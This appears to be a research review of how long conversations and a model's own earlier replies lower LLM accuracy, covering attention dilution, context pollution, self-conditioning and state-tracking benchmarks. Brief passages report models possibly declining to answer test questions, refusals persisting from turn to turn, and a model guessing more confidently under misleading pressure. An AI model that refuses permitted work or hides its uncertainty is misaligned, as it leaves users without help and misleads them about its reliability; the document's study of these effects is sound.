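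The results for Claude, the fifth model, are hard to use. Its scores for the sums and the programs are identical at every length, so one row is probably a copying error. On the multiple-choice questions, its score falls from 82.2 to 14.6, well below the 25 that random guessing among four options would give. Worse reasoning alone would not lower the score below chance, so Claude may have declined to answer or used a format that the scoring did not recognise.

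Du and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse by shortening the context. The model first recited the evidence, then answered in a fresh context that held only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's arithmetic score from 35.5 to 66.7. Without filler, it raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2, so reciting seems to help a little regardless of length. Most of the gain with filler must therefore have come from removing the long context.

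### Why extra tokens might do harm

One proposed mechanism lies in the way models weigh earlier text. When a model processes a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones and gives each a score for relevance. A standard formula, called softmax, turns the scores s₁ to s_n into attention weights:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_n))

The attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the result, and they sum to one. Every added token, even an irrelevant one, therefore takes some weight away from the others.

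Suppose that one token holds the needed fact and scores 8, while all the others score 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token gets a weight of 2,981 / (2,981 + n − 1):

| Tokens in the context | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The fact dominates the result when the context is 1,000 tokens long, but at 100,000 tokens it makes up about a thirtieth of the result, and the rest is an average of irrelevant text.

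A distractor lowers the relevant token's weight far more than a filler token does. If four distractors each score 7, each takes as much weight as about 1,100 irrelevant tokens, and at 1,000 tokens the relevant token's weight drops from 75% to 36%. However, the example doesn't explain Chroma's finding that distractors did more harm in longer texts, because adding filler shrinks the weights of the relevant token and the distractors in the same proportion.

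Real models can do much better than the example, which describes a single attention head, the component that computes one such set of weights. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads spread over dozens of layers. Some heads can specialise in names or dates and others in the start of a message, and later layers can build on what earlier ones pick out. The contributions of the irrelevant tokens may also partly cancel out, in which case a weight of 3% would be enough for the model to use the relevant information.

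Training can also raise the scores. To keep 75% of the attention among 100,000 tokens, the relevant token needs a score of 12.6 instead of 8. Each tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to the score it needs, so a model can in principle learn to compensate for a longer context.

Another possible cause is the distance between tokens. Models take this distance into account, and they may handle long distances badly because their training data contains few examples of them. A training text of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens that are d positions apart, so a text of 100,000 tokens has 99,900 pairs at a distance of 100 but only 100 pairs at a distance of 99,900. Much shorter texts, which are far more common, contain no pairs that far apart.

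Du and colleagues favour this explanation and cite earlier work that traces poor results on long inputs to the uneven mix of positions in training. The explanation fits their masking experiment, where the filler had no attention weight and so could not dilute attention to the rest of the input. It could also explain why the larger models did better, if their developers trained them on more long texts.

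But distance can't fully explain the drop either. In another version of the experiment, the spaces came first and the evidence sat directly before the question, so the distance between them stayed the same at every length. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. So at least two causes seem to lower accuracy in these small models, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in the large ones.

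### Scores for current models

Benchmarks for long contexts have become harder since the first needle tests. RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, adds tasks such as following a chain of variables and answering questions from a collection of documents, all at fixed lengths. When Du and colleagues ran GPT-4o on two of RULER's question sets, the model's score fell from 90.4 to 88.2 on one and from 71.2 to 63.2 on the other as the context grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

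More recent models have been through GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI. The model gets a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names and has to explore the network step by step from a given starting point. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's list of nodes matches the correct one. The website Agentpedia reports these results from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanied Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

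| Size of the test | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| One million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

Both models fall short of a perfect score by more than twice as much when the text is four times as long. But on a simpler version of the test, which asks only which nodes link directly to a given node, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It makes many more errors at that length when the search takes several steps, so how long a text it can handle reliably depends on the task.

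As Chroma points out, GraphWalks gets harder as the list gets longer, because there is a larger network to search. Some of the loss in accuracy at a million tokens would therefore probably occur even if length itself did no harm. Another website, jc-aiwiki, lists the same scores for a million tokens and reports that those for Mythos 5 are averages over five trials with reasoning at its maximum. Users who choose quick answers may therefore see lower accuracy.

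Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 itself, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, on benchmarks for coding, science and office work. Some of these tasks probably involve long contexts, but none of the benchmarks varies the context length while keeping the task the same, so the results can't show which company's model stays most accurate in a long chat.

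Anthropic writes that the earlier Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". The model's context window holds only one million tokens, so such a task has to span more than one context. Anthropic also credits the model's use of its own notes. The claim is therefore about the model combined with a way of managing its context, and it does not include an accuracy figure for a single long context.

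RULER and GraphWalks also leave out most of what makes up a conversation. The model gets everything in one message and answers once, so the text includes none of its own earlier replies. GraphWalks doesn't include a user who refers loosely to something from an hour ago or corrects an earlier statement. A good score shows that a model can find and combine exact items in a long text, but a long chat requires much more than that.

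### Conversations that grew without a decline

Some experiments with actual conversations found no general harm from length. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, used 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They asked each question either at the first turn or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 other turns.

The earlier turns were of four kinds. The first was procedural, such as asking the model to confirm that it would not guess. The second discussed the topic of the question, and the third discussed invented terms related to it. The fourth pushed the model towards the wrong answer, for example by having it promise not to say "Yes" just to please the user.

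All three models were small and open. Phi-4-mini became more accurate with length in all four kinds of conversation. DeepSeek 7B improved in three of them and showed no significant change in the misleading kind. Qwen2.5 7B improved in the procedural conversations and stayed level in two others. In the misleading ones, it became less accurate as the chat grew and said "I don't know" less often, which would have made its errors harder for users to notice.

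This is good evidence against the idea that every extra turn lowers accuracy regardless of its content. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tokens, because the turns were short and the longest conversations had only 21 of them. The added turns were also not neutral. The procedural ones told the model how to answer, which may be why they helped. DeepSeek had the most room to improve, because at the first turn it answered only 14% of the questions correctly and replied "I don't know" to 42%. In the misleading conversations, each extra block of turns repeated the pressure, so length and pressure increased together.

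The contexts were much longer in the experiment by Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*. A simulated user asks the model to build a website and requests additions or changes over ten turns. The model's code stays in the history, so the context can easily exceed 100,000 tokens. At the end, an AI agent operates the website in a browser and checks it against a list of requirements. For comparison, the model also gets all the requests in one message. The table shows the percentage of requirements met by four of the 20 models:

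| Model | All requests in one message | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 24.7 |

Gemini and GPT-4o did better when the work came in steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 started well but fulfilled a much smaller share of each turn's requests in later turns. Wu and colleagues conclude that decline in long contexts depends on the model. The model that did best on the single message lost 32 points over ten turns, so short-prompt scores would have been a poor way to choose a model for this job.

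Besides being longer, the ten-turn version includes the model's own earlier code and spreads out the requests. To examine length more directly, Wu and colleagues capped the size of Claude Sonnet 4's replies in 12 of the dialogues, which kept the history shorter. Lowering the cap from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens raised the score from 42.0 to 47.8, even though the lower cap cut off 88% of the replies. The score on the same dialogues was 76.1 when the requests were in one message.

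A gain of under six points on 12 dialogues is weak evidence, and it closes only a small part of the gap. But the test can't show that length plays a minor role. Ten replies of up to 10,000 tokens each still make a long history, so the test didn't measure Claude's accuracy on the ten-turn task in a short context.

New code from all the models also often overwrote working features, a problem that Wu and colleagues distinguish from the effects of length. GPT-4o otherwise coped well with long contexts, but its finished websites no longer met 21.4% of the requirements that it had met at earlier turns. When the researchers repeated all the earlier requests to it, the loss fell to 6.3% and the overall score rose from 56.0 to 62.3. The repetition made the context longer, but the added text was relevant to the task.

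## How much harm comes from the model's own earlier replies?

The repeated requests in the website test show that the effect of extra text depends on its content. In an ordinary chat, the model writes most of that text, and its earlier replies are not marked as right or wrong.

### How a reply becomes evidence for the next one

A language model learns in training to produce text that is likely to follow what it has read, so it quickly picks up patterns. Given three product descriptions in the same format, it will usually write a fourth that matches without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning, and developers rely on it when they put examples into a prompt. The model's earlier replies can also serve as examples of what a reply in this conversation looks like, even when they contain mistakes.

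Huang and colleagues describe a case from GPT-5.2. A user asked for a function that plots a table of data with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a map. The model's code measured similarity by the Jaccard distance, which suits yes-or-no data. The user later asked for t-SNE, another method of this kind. When the UMAP code was in its context, GPT-5.2 reworked the old function and kept the Jaccard setting. When a placeholder replaced its earlier replies, it wrote a new function with standard settings. A judge model scored the reworked function 3 out of 10 and the new one 8 out of 10.

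Huang and colleagues call the Jaccard setting a bug, saying it is incompatible with the t-SNE solver in the code library scikit-learn. That is doubtful, because scikit-learn's t-SNE accepts the Jaccard distance. A user who writes only "Use TSNE instead" may also well want to keep the other settings. The example shows a setting passing from one reply to the next, but the setting may not have done any harm.

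The harm is clearer in a conversation with the small model Qwen3-4B about novels with child narrators. The model wrote a paper that listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, though both have adult narrators. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither novel and asked for an abstract. The model copied its faulty list into the abstract, but it didn't make this mistake when it could not see its earlier replies.

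### How often it happens

To estimate how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. It checked every reply from the second turn onward for five types of context pollution:

| Type | What happens | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | The model continues with the content or task of an earlier reply and misses the user's latest instruction | 39 |
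| Code carryover | Faulty code returns, or the syntax of a language the user no longer wants | 30 |
| Factual hallucination carryover | An invented fact returns as if it were true | 27 |
| Reasoning trace carryover | Long-winded reasoning or habits of style return or grow | 6 |
| Formula carryover | A formula returns where it is wrong | 1 |

In total, the judge flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), in 59 of the 150 conversations (39.3%). The five counts add up to 103, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain.

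The flagged replies cluster in certain conversations. If they were spread at random, about half of the conversations would contain at least one. Clustering would be expected if errors persist once they appear, but it would also occur if some conversations were harder than others.

The figures depend heavily on the judge. Huang and colleagues reviewed some of the flagged replies by hand, but they don't estimate how many cases the judge missed or flagged wrongly. The judge also had to guess whether an earlier reply caused a later error, because a model that learned a false fact in training may state it twice, whether or not it can see the first statement.

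### Replacing the replies with filler

To test whether earlier replies cause the errors, Huang and colleagues regenerated the 96 replies in the three most common categories. They first replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. The replacement text came from Wikipedia or, in the coding cases, from random Python programs. The same judge found no context pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

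This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge checks for harmful carry-over from earlier replies, and a random Wikipedia passage contains almost nothing that could carry over into a conversation about something else. The count would probably have dropped to nearly zero even if the new replies were just as bad in other ways, and the test doesn't measure how good they were.

The 96 cases were also selected because they had gone wrong. GPT-5.2's replies vary from run to run, so some of the faults would have disappeared on a second try with the original history. Huang and colleagues report no such rerun. Their test still makes it unlikely that length alone caused these particular faults, since an equally long history with other content did not reproduce them.

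In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, which it described as "unrelated garbage text". This suggests it treated whatever appeared in the history in place of its replies as its own work.

Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy on 103 of Laban and Hayashi's sharded arithmetic problems. Accuracy partly recovered when a placeholder replaced the model's earlier replies. In one of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail early on and built on it. In another, it had carried faulty reasoning from turn to turn until it declared the problem impossible. But the placeholder also shortened the context, which may explain some of the recovery.

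### Maths problems with and without the replies

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, used 48 problems of four to nine turns from the same collection and settled the analysis before collecting data. Three models answered each problem twice, once with their own earlier replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. Every reply had to end with a final answer or a line saying that the model needed more information.

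| Model | Correct with replies kept | Correct with replies removed | Difference in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.21 |

The losses for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral are statistically significant, but Llama's isn't. With only 48 problems, the experiment could easily miss a real loss of 0.10, so the result for Llama is no evidence that its replies were harmless.

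Mistral's earlier replies may have been correct even in the conversations where it failed. With those replies in the context, it tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, when it had everything it needed. Asking was the right response at most earlier turns, and the model apparently continued the pattern. The fixed wording of the request may have made the pattern easier to copy than in an ordinary chat.

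Şenol points out that removing the replies also shortens the context and moves the user's messages closer together. Length is unlikely to explain a loss this large in arithmetic problems of at most nine turns, but the experiment can't rule it out.

### Neutral replies in 2,973 conversations

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller average effect across a wider range of tasks. They recorded conversations on Laban and Hayashi's six tasks with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again.

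With neutral replies, the average score over 2,973 conversations rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a gain of 0.027, 95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Receiving the task in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so the neutral replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The average is small, but it combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on the tool-calling task and fell by 0.133 on the Python task. Four of the models gained, while DeepSeek lost 0.149. On the tasks with right-or-wrong scores, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second run, even at a temperature of zero.

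Li and colleagues don't explain why the Python scores fell. A likely reason is that earlier replies contain useful drafts. A model only has to adjust its last version of a function if that version is still in the conversation, but has to start from nothing if the reply has been replaced with "Acknowledged". In the tool-calling task, an early reply is more likely to be an incomplete set of calls, and the model does better without it.

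To separate the effect of content from that of length, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 264 conversations, replacing each original reply with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to match the original word count. The short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. Almost all of the gain therefore came from removing the content, and shortening the text added nothing measurable.

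This is better evidence than the Wikipedia filler, because it measures whether the answers were right and doesn't select conversations because they went wrong. But texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, and a model may find it easier to ignore one word repeated 300 times than 300 words of normal prose. The conversations were also short, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in contexts of 100,000 tokens.

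### Changing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also looked for the individual replies that caused the harm. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the full instruction. In each, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", had the model rewrite all the later replies, and compared the final score with the original. They then restored the reply and repeated the test with the next one.

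At least one of these edits raised the score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%). On the right-or-wrong tasks, a single edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations. In an average conversation, however, 57.6% of the edits changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% made the result worse. The effect hardly depended on how far the edited reply was from the end of the conversation.

The 63.7% figure overstates how often a single bad reply is to blame. Each conversation had about six edits, and each edit gave the model a fresh attempt at a task it had failed. If a fresh attempt had a 10% chance of helping by luck alone, 47% of the conversations would improve at least once in six attempts.

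Li and colleagues therefore ran a control on 40 of the conversations with Qwen3-14B, in which the model rewrote the later replies without any edit to an earlier one. Compared with this control, 57 of 219 edits raised the score, 35 lowered it and 127 left it unchanged. The average gain was 0.085, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. However, the method can't identify a harmful reply in advance, because it has to try editing each reply in turn and check the result against a known answer.

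### Guesses that displace the evidence

*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) shows what a model may neglect when its own replies are in the context. In the study, a user thinks of an object in a short video and gives clues such as "It collides with something blue." The model receives 24 frames of the video at the start, and they stay in the context, so it can check every guess against them.

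The 18 models answered 50.0% of the questions correctly when the clues came as a list in one message, and 39.3% when they came one per turn. On a subset of the questions, Suresh and colleagues hid the earlier replies from several open models and kept all other tokens at their original positions, so a change of position can't explain the gains:

| Model | All clues in one paragraph (%) | One clue per turn (%) | One clue per turn, replies hidden (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
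|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 31.3 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1 | 44.5 | 49.7 | 68% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 58% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 57.0 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 75% |

These shares are much larger than the one-seventh that Li and colleagues recovered. The early replies in this task are mostly guesses made with too few clues, so hiding them from the model takes away little useful information. But hiding them never recovered the whole loss, so some of it must come from other sources, such as having to combine clues from separate messages.

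Suresh and colleagues then greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from greying out the same number of other frames. A model that relies on the video should do worse when the relevant frames are missing. With all the clues in one message, the difference between the two drops averaged 15.0 points over seven models. In the turn-by-turn version it was only 5.7, and it rose to 13.7 when the researchers deleted the earlier replies. The models relied less on the video when their earlier guesses were in the conversation.

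Planting a wrong guess in a model's earlier replies lowered accuracy in all six models tested, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4.1 lost 2.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 28.9.

The study also shows that neutral replies can lower a model's score. Replacing the earlier replies with "Noted." raised the scores of four models but lowered Kimi-VL-A3B's from 20.8% to 7.9%. That model copied "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions. Similar copying could explain DeepSeek's loss with "Acknowledged", though Li and colleagues don't report checking for it.

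### Errors that lead to more errors

The planted guesses were wrong answers to the same question that the model had to answer at the end. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether past errors also cause new ones. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. It then gets one word per turn and has to add that word's number to a running total. An answer counts as right if the model adds correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't make all the later answers count as wrong.

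Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, a decline that must come from the longer conversation. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this further decline self-conditioning and suggest that it may come from in-context learning, with the model treating the wrong sums in its history as examples to follow.

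Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse just as smaller models did when it had errors.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, with thinking turned on, they kept the same accuracy even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct results may weaken the tendency to produce the most likely continuation, and that removing the model's reasoning from previous turns may also help. Instructing models to check their earlier answers worked less well, partly because the checks used up the context and contained errors themselves.

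Reasoning probably helps less in ordinary chats. In the adding task, the model can work out the correct total from the word list and the user's messages, without its earlier replies. But a user who asks for changes to an essay wants the model to work from its earlier reply. In the experiment with real conversations, the judge flagged 14% of GPT-5.2's replies even with reasoning turned on. In the video study, however, the reasoning model o3 lost the least performance of the 18 models.

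The adding task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in failures of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. They read other researchers' notes on three benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. These percentages are impressions from reading, and they don't show that earlier errors caused later ones.

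### How strongly behaviour persists

Not every kind of behaviour carries over equally. In Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, models answered series of related questions, and the researchers recorded whether each answer showed a certain behaviour. Let a be the chance that the behaviour appears after a turn that had it, and b the chance that it appears after a turn that didn't. Their measure of persistence is

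a + (1 − b) = 1 + (a − b).

The score equals 1 if the previous turn makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31 over all the tests. It was highest for refusals. On one dataset, three open models refused 90% of requests after a refusal and about 33% after an answer, which gives a score of 1.57. For false statements, the score was only 1.12 to 1.13.

Let a be the chance that a behaviour appears in a turn if it appeared in the previous one, and b the chance if it didn't. If a and b stay constant, the behaviour appears in a share b / (1 − a + b) of turns in the long run. Suppose a model makes an error after 5% of its correct replies. If errors don't carry over, 5% of all its replies will be wrong. If the chance of an error after a wrong reply is 50%, about 9% of all replies will be wrong, and if it is 80%, 20% will be.

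However, the measure doesn't isolate the effect of the history, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one even in a new chat. The persistence faded when the researchers shuffled the questions, as it should if the similarity of neighbouring questions caused it. To isolate the effect of the history, the experiment would need a version in which the model answers each question without seeing the others.

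### Why the results differ so much

Much of the spread comes from the choice of cases. Conversations that have already failed can hardly get worse, so an edit appears to help more there than in a sample that includes successes. Tests on failures therefore can't show how much an average user would gain.

The harm also depends on the task. Early replies do the most harm when they are guesses at something the user is still describing, as in the arithmetic and video tasks. They help when they contain work that the next reply should build on. They may make little difference when the user asks about something new. In the medical threads from Reddit, replacing the models' own replies with physicians' mostly failed to raise the scores on follow-up questions.

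Even within the same task, a small change in conditions can determine whether a model's own replies do harm. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models over 36 turns, with either their own replies or the correct ones in the history. On average, the correct history did not significantly improve one measure of overlap with the reference answers. But under one prompt with too many detailed instructions, the models that saw their own replies deteriorated within ten turns and never recovered, while those with the correct history remained stable.

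There is good evidence that content matters more than length in short chats, at least for tasks that arrive in pieces. Li and colleagues found the same gain with short and long neutral replies, and the largest models in the adding task handled 100 turns as long as the history was free of errors. There is less support for the idea that length matters more in very long chats.

The second half is plausible but untested. Chroma's needle tests and the experiments with blank filler show that tens of thousands of extra tokens can lower accuracy even when the context contains no earlier replies. They don't show that the harm from the replies' content shrinks as a chat grows. That harm may well increase, because a longer history contains more errors to copy. Şenol's second study, with conversations of 100 turns, found a far larger loss but can't separate the effects of length, accumulated errors and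 the growing number of facts to track.

To separate the effect of the replies' content from that of their length, researchers would need to repeat the equal-length replacement that Li and colleagues used, but in chats of 100,000 tokens or more and with natural text instead of one repeated word. The content would be the cause if neutral replies of full length restored most of the accuracy, and the length would be the cause if only shorter ones did.

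## What happens to accuracy over a hundred turns, and can the fall be detected?

Most of the experiments with replaced replies ended within ten turns. Many real chats go on much longer, and over a hundred turns even a model that rarely makes mistakes has a hundred chances to make one.

### Small risks over many turns

Suppose that every turn carries a 1% risk of an error, that the risk doesn't depend on what happened before, and that nobody ever repairs an error. The share of conversations that are still sound after t turns is then 0.99 to the power of t, which is 37% after 100 turns. If the risk is 5%, only 36% are sound after 20 turns. In general, if p is the chance of getting one turn right, the share of sound conversations falls to s after

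t = ln(s) / ln(p) turns.

| Risk of an error per turn | Turns until half of the conversations contain an error | Conversations still sound after 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to agents on long tasks. If the risk of failure is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

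It is a strong assumption that the risk of error is the same at every turn. In the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect at the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors at turn 15. A constant risk would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that fall, which is too high to fit the first turn. The risk rose during the task, partly because errors in the conversation history led to new ones.

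The risk can also depend on how much the model has to do. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models a short version of each problem and a longer one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the first steps of the longer version, even though those steps were the same in both. The longer version also had longer lookup lists, which seem to account for the largest part of the effect.

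Differences between conversations have the opposite effect on the average. If half of all conversations carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per turn, the average risk at the start is 1%, but 57% of the conversations have not failed after 100 turns, compared with 37% if every conversation carried a 1% risk. The riskier conversations tend to fail early, which leaves a safer group, so the risk appears to decline even though it is constant within each conversation. Zhao proves more generally that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the risk within a task rises or falls.

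Finally, many errors do no lasting harm. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, that errors cluster, and that models often correct themselves. They are disputing a well-known argument that language models must fail at long texts because a 1% error rate per token leaves only 37% of 100-token passages correct. Their paper combines other researchers' findings and doesn't measure the error rates in its formula, but the same reasoning applies to chats. If later answers depend on only ten of a hundred turns, a 1% risk of error per turn leaves about 90% of conversations sound.

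Accuracy over many turns therefore depends heavily on the type of conversation. In a quiz with unrelated questions, a model with a 1% risk of error on each question has a 99% chance of getting the hundredth right, regardless of its earlier answers. When a model keeps a running balance, one uncorrected error can make every later answer wrong.

### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

Şenol tested conversations of the second kind. In each, the user reports changes to a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the liquids in laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. A message might mention a delivery, a transfer and a correction, sometimes with irrelevant sentences in between. Each message ends with a question, for example about a total, a difference or what a further change would do. A program keeps an exact record, so all 100 answers can be checked.

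The questions have 12 levels of difficulty, and each level adds something like another event per turn or another term in the question. Şenol first tested every model on single questions to find which levels were easy for it (about 75% to 92% correct) and which were hard (35% to 65%). Some conversations stayed easy or hard throughout, while others changed difficulty at fixed turns. Harder questions could not explain any fall in accuracy in the conversations that stayed easy.

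Three models each went through 30 conversations in two versions. One version included the full history, with the model's own earlier answers, and the other included only the new message and a state summary from the program. Suppose that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part at turn 7 and the user asks at turn 8 how many it has. A model with the full history has to work this out from the transcript, while a model with the summary can read the current number there.

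The table shows the share of correct answers over all difficulty schedules:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the full history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within about twenty turns. It also fell in the conversations that stayed easy. After turn 20, accuracy was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. In another schedule, where the questions became hard and then easy again, accuracy recovered at the end with the summary but not with the full history.

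Over all 100 turns, accuracy with the summary was 0.52 higher for GPT-4o-mini, 0.55 for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma. The summary also cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

After the first five turns, accuracy fell more slowly than it would if errors were never repaired. Without repair, a constant 16% risk of error per turn would match the first five turns, but accuracy would then average 0.14 over turns 6 to 20 and almost zero after that. Measured accuracy was roughly twice as high over turns 6 to 20 and then levelled off near 0.1. The models evidently got some answers right after earlier mistakes. They could do so because the questions concern different parts of the record and the user's messages are still there to recalculate from.

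The experiment can't show why accuracy fell so steeply. The summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier answers and leaves it fewer updates to make, so the effects of length, past errors and the number of updates can't be separated. Şenol's shorter maths problems are better evidence that a model's own replies lower its accuracy, but the losses there were much smaller.

The summary was also always correct, because a program had written it. A summary by the model itself would probably help less.

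All three models are modest by current standards. Şenol had to leave out a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well even on the hardest levels of the ladder. Newer models would therefore probably stay accurate for longer on these questions. Whether their accuracy would fall similarly on harder ones is unknown.

### Two hundred turns of recall

Another long test had the opposite result. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts.

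GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right at turn 142, when Ma and Liu stopped for lack of time. By then it had received about 114,000 tokens of distracting text, at an average of 600 words per message. DeepSeek had all 12 right at turn 200. Ma and Liu had expected both models to start forgetting much earlier.

The test is easier than it sounds because the models often repeated the facts in their summaries. They could copy a fact from a recent reply and rarely had to find it a hundred turns back. Ma and Liu also seem to have run only one conversation per model. They describe the task as mostly retrieval and think a problem that the model has to solve step by step over many turns might give a different result.

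When the user proposed changing the project's codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu count this as a success because the model kept to its first instructions. In Şenol's conversations, which require the model to keep track of changes, a model that hesitated to accept one would give wrong answers from then on.

### Why recalling a fact and tracking a state come apart

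A model can do very well on a recall test and still fail at bookkeeping, even with no earlier mistakes in its context. It needs to find only one place in the text to recall a codename, but it may have to find and combine every delivery, transfer and correction to work out a stock level. If it handles each of 40 events correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the total right only about 67% of the time.

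Models also have difficulty when there is nothing to add up and each new value replaces the old one, as with a patient's current blood pressure. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with a text that updates the values of 46 categories in mixed order, between three and 400 times each. The model has to give the last value for every category.

Accuracy fell in all the models tested, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The decline was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. Accuracy also fell when the number of updates rose but the input length stayed the same, so longer text can't explain the result.

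Larger models did better, but a larger context window made no significant difference. Instructions to forget the old values hardly helped. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The largest were still fairly accurate after 400 updates per category, so current models can probably handle more.

Old values cause trouble because a correction doesn't delete them. A language model processes text in order, and later tokens can't change what it has already computed for earlier ones. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for traces of old values inside eight open models during conversations about tasks such as travel bookings. After the user changed a value, a simple classifier could identify the old value from the model's internal state at the place where the user first gave it. The classifier was right 87% to 90% of the time for the old value, compared with 50% for guessing, and 89%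 to 94% for the new value.

The old values also continued to influence the models. When Dokme and Heck stopped a model from using the sentence that gave a replaced value, its preference moved away from that value. The effect was a bit less than half as strong as when the value was still current. At the turn of the change, all eight models relied more on the new sentence than on the old one. Four turns later, none clearly did, and four of the eight relied more on the old one.

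A model therefore has to determine which of two values in its context is right, and then act on it. A recall test with fixed facts usually doesn't require this.

### Long spoken conversations

Some conversations fail for reasons that have little to do with memory. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models that can listen and speak at the same time. Each model had 90 conversations with a simulated user, and each conversation was planned to last ten minutes. The simulator ended the session if the model failed to respond three times in a row.

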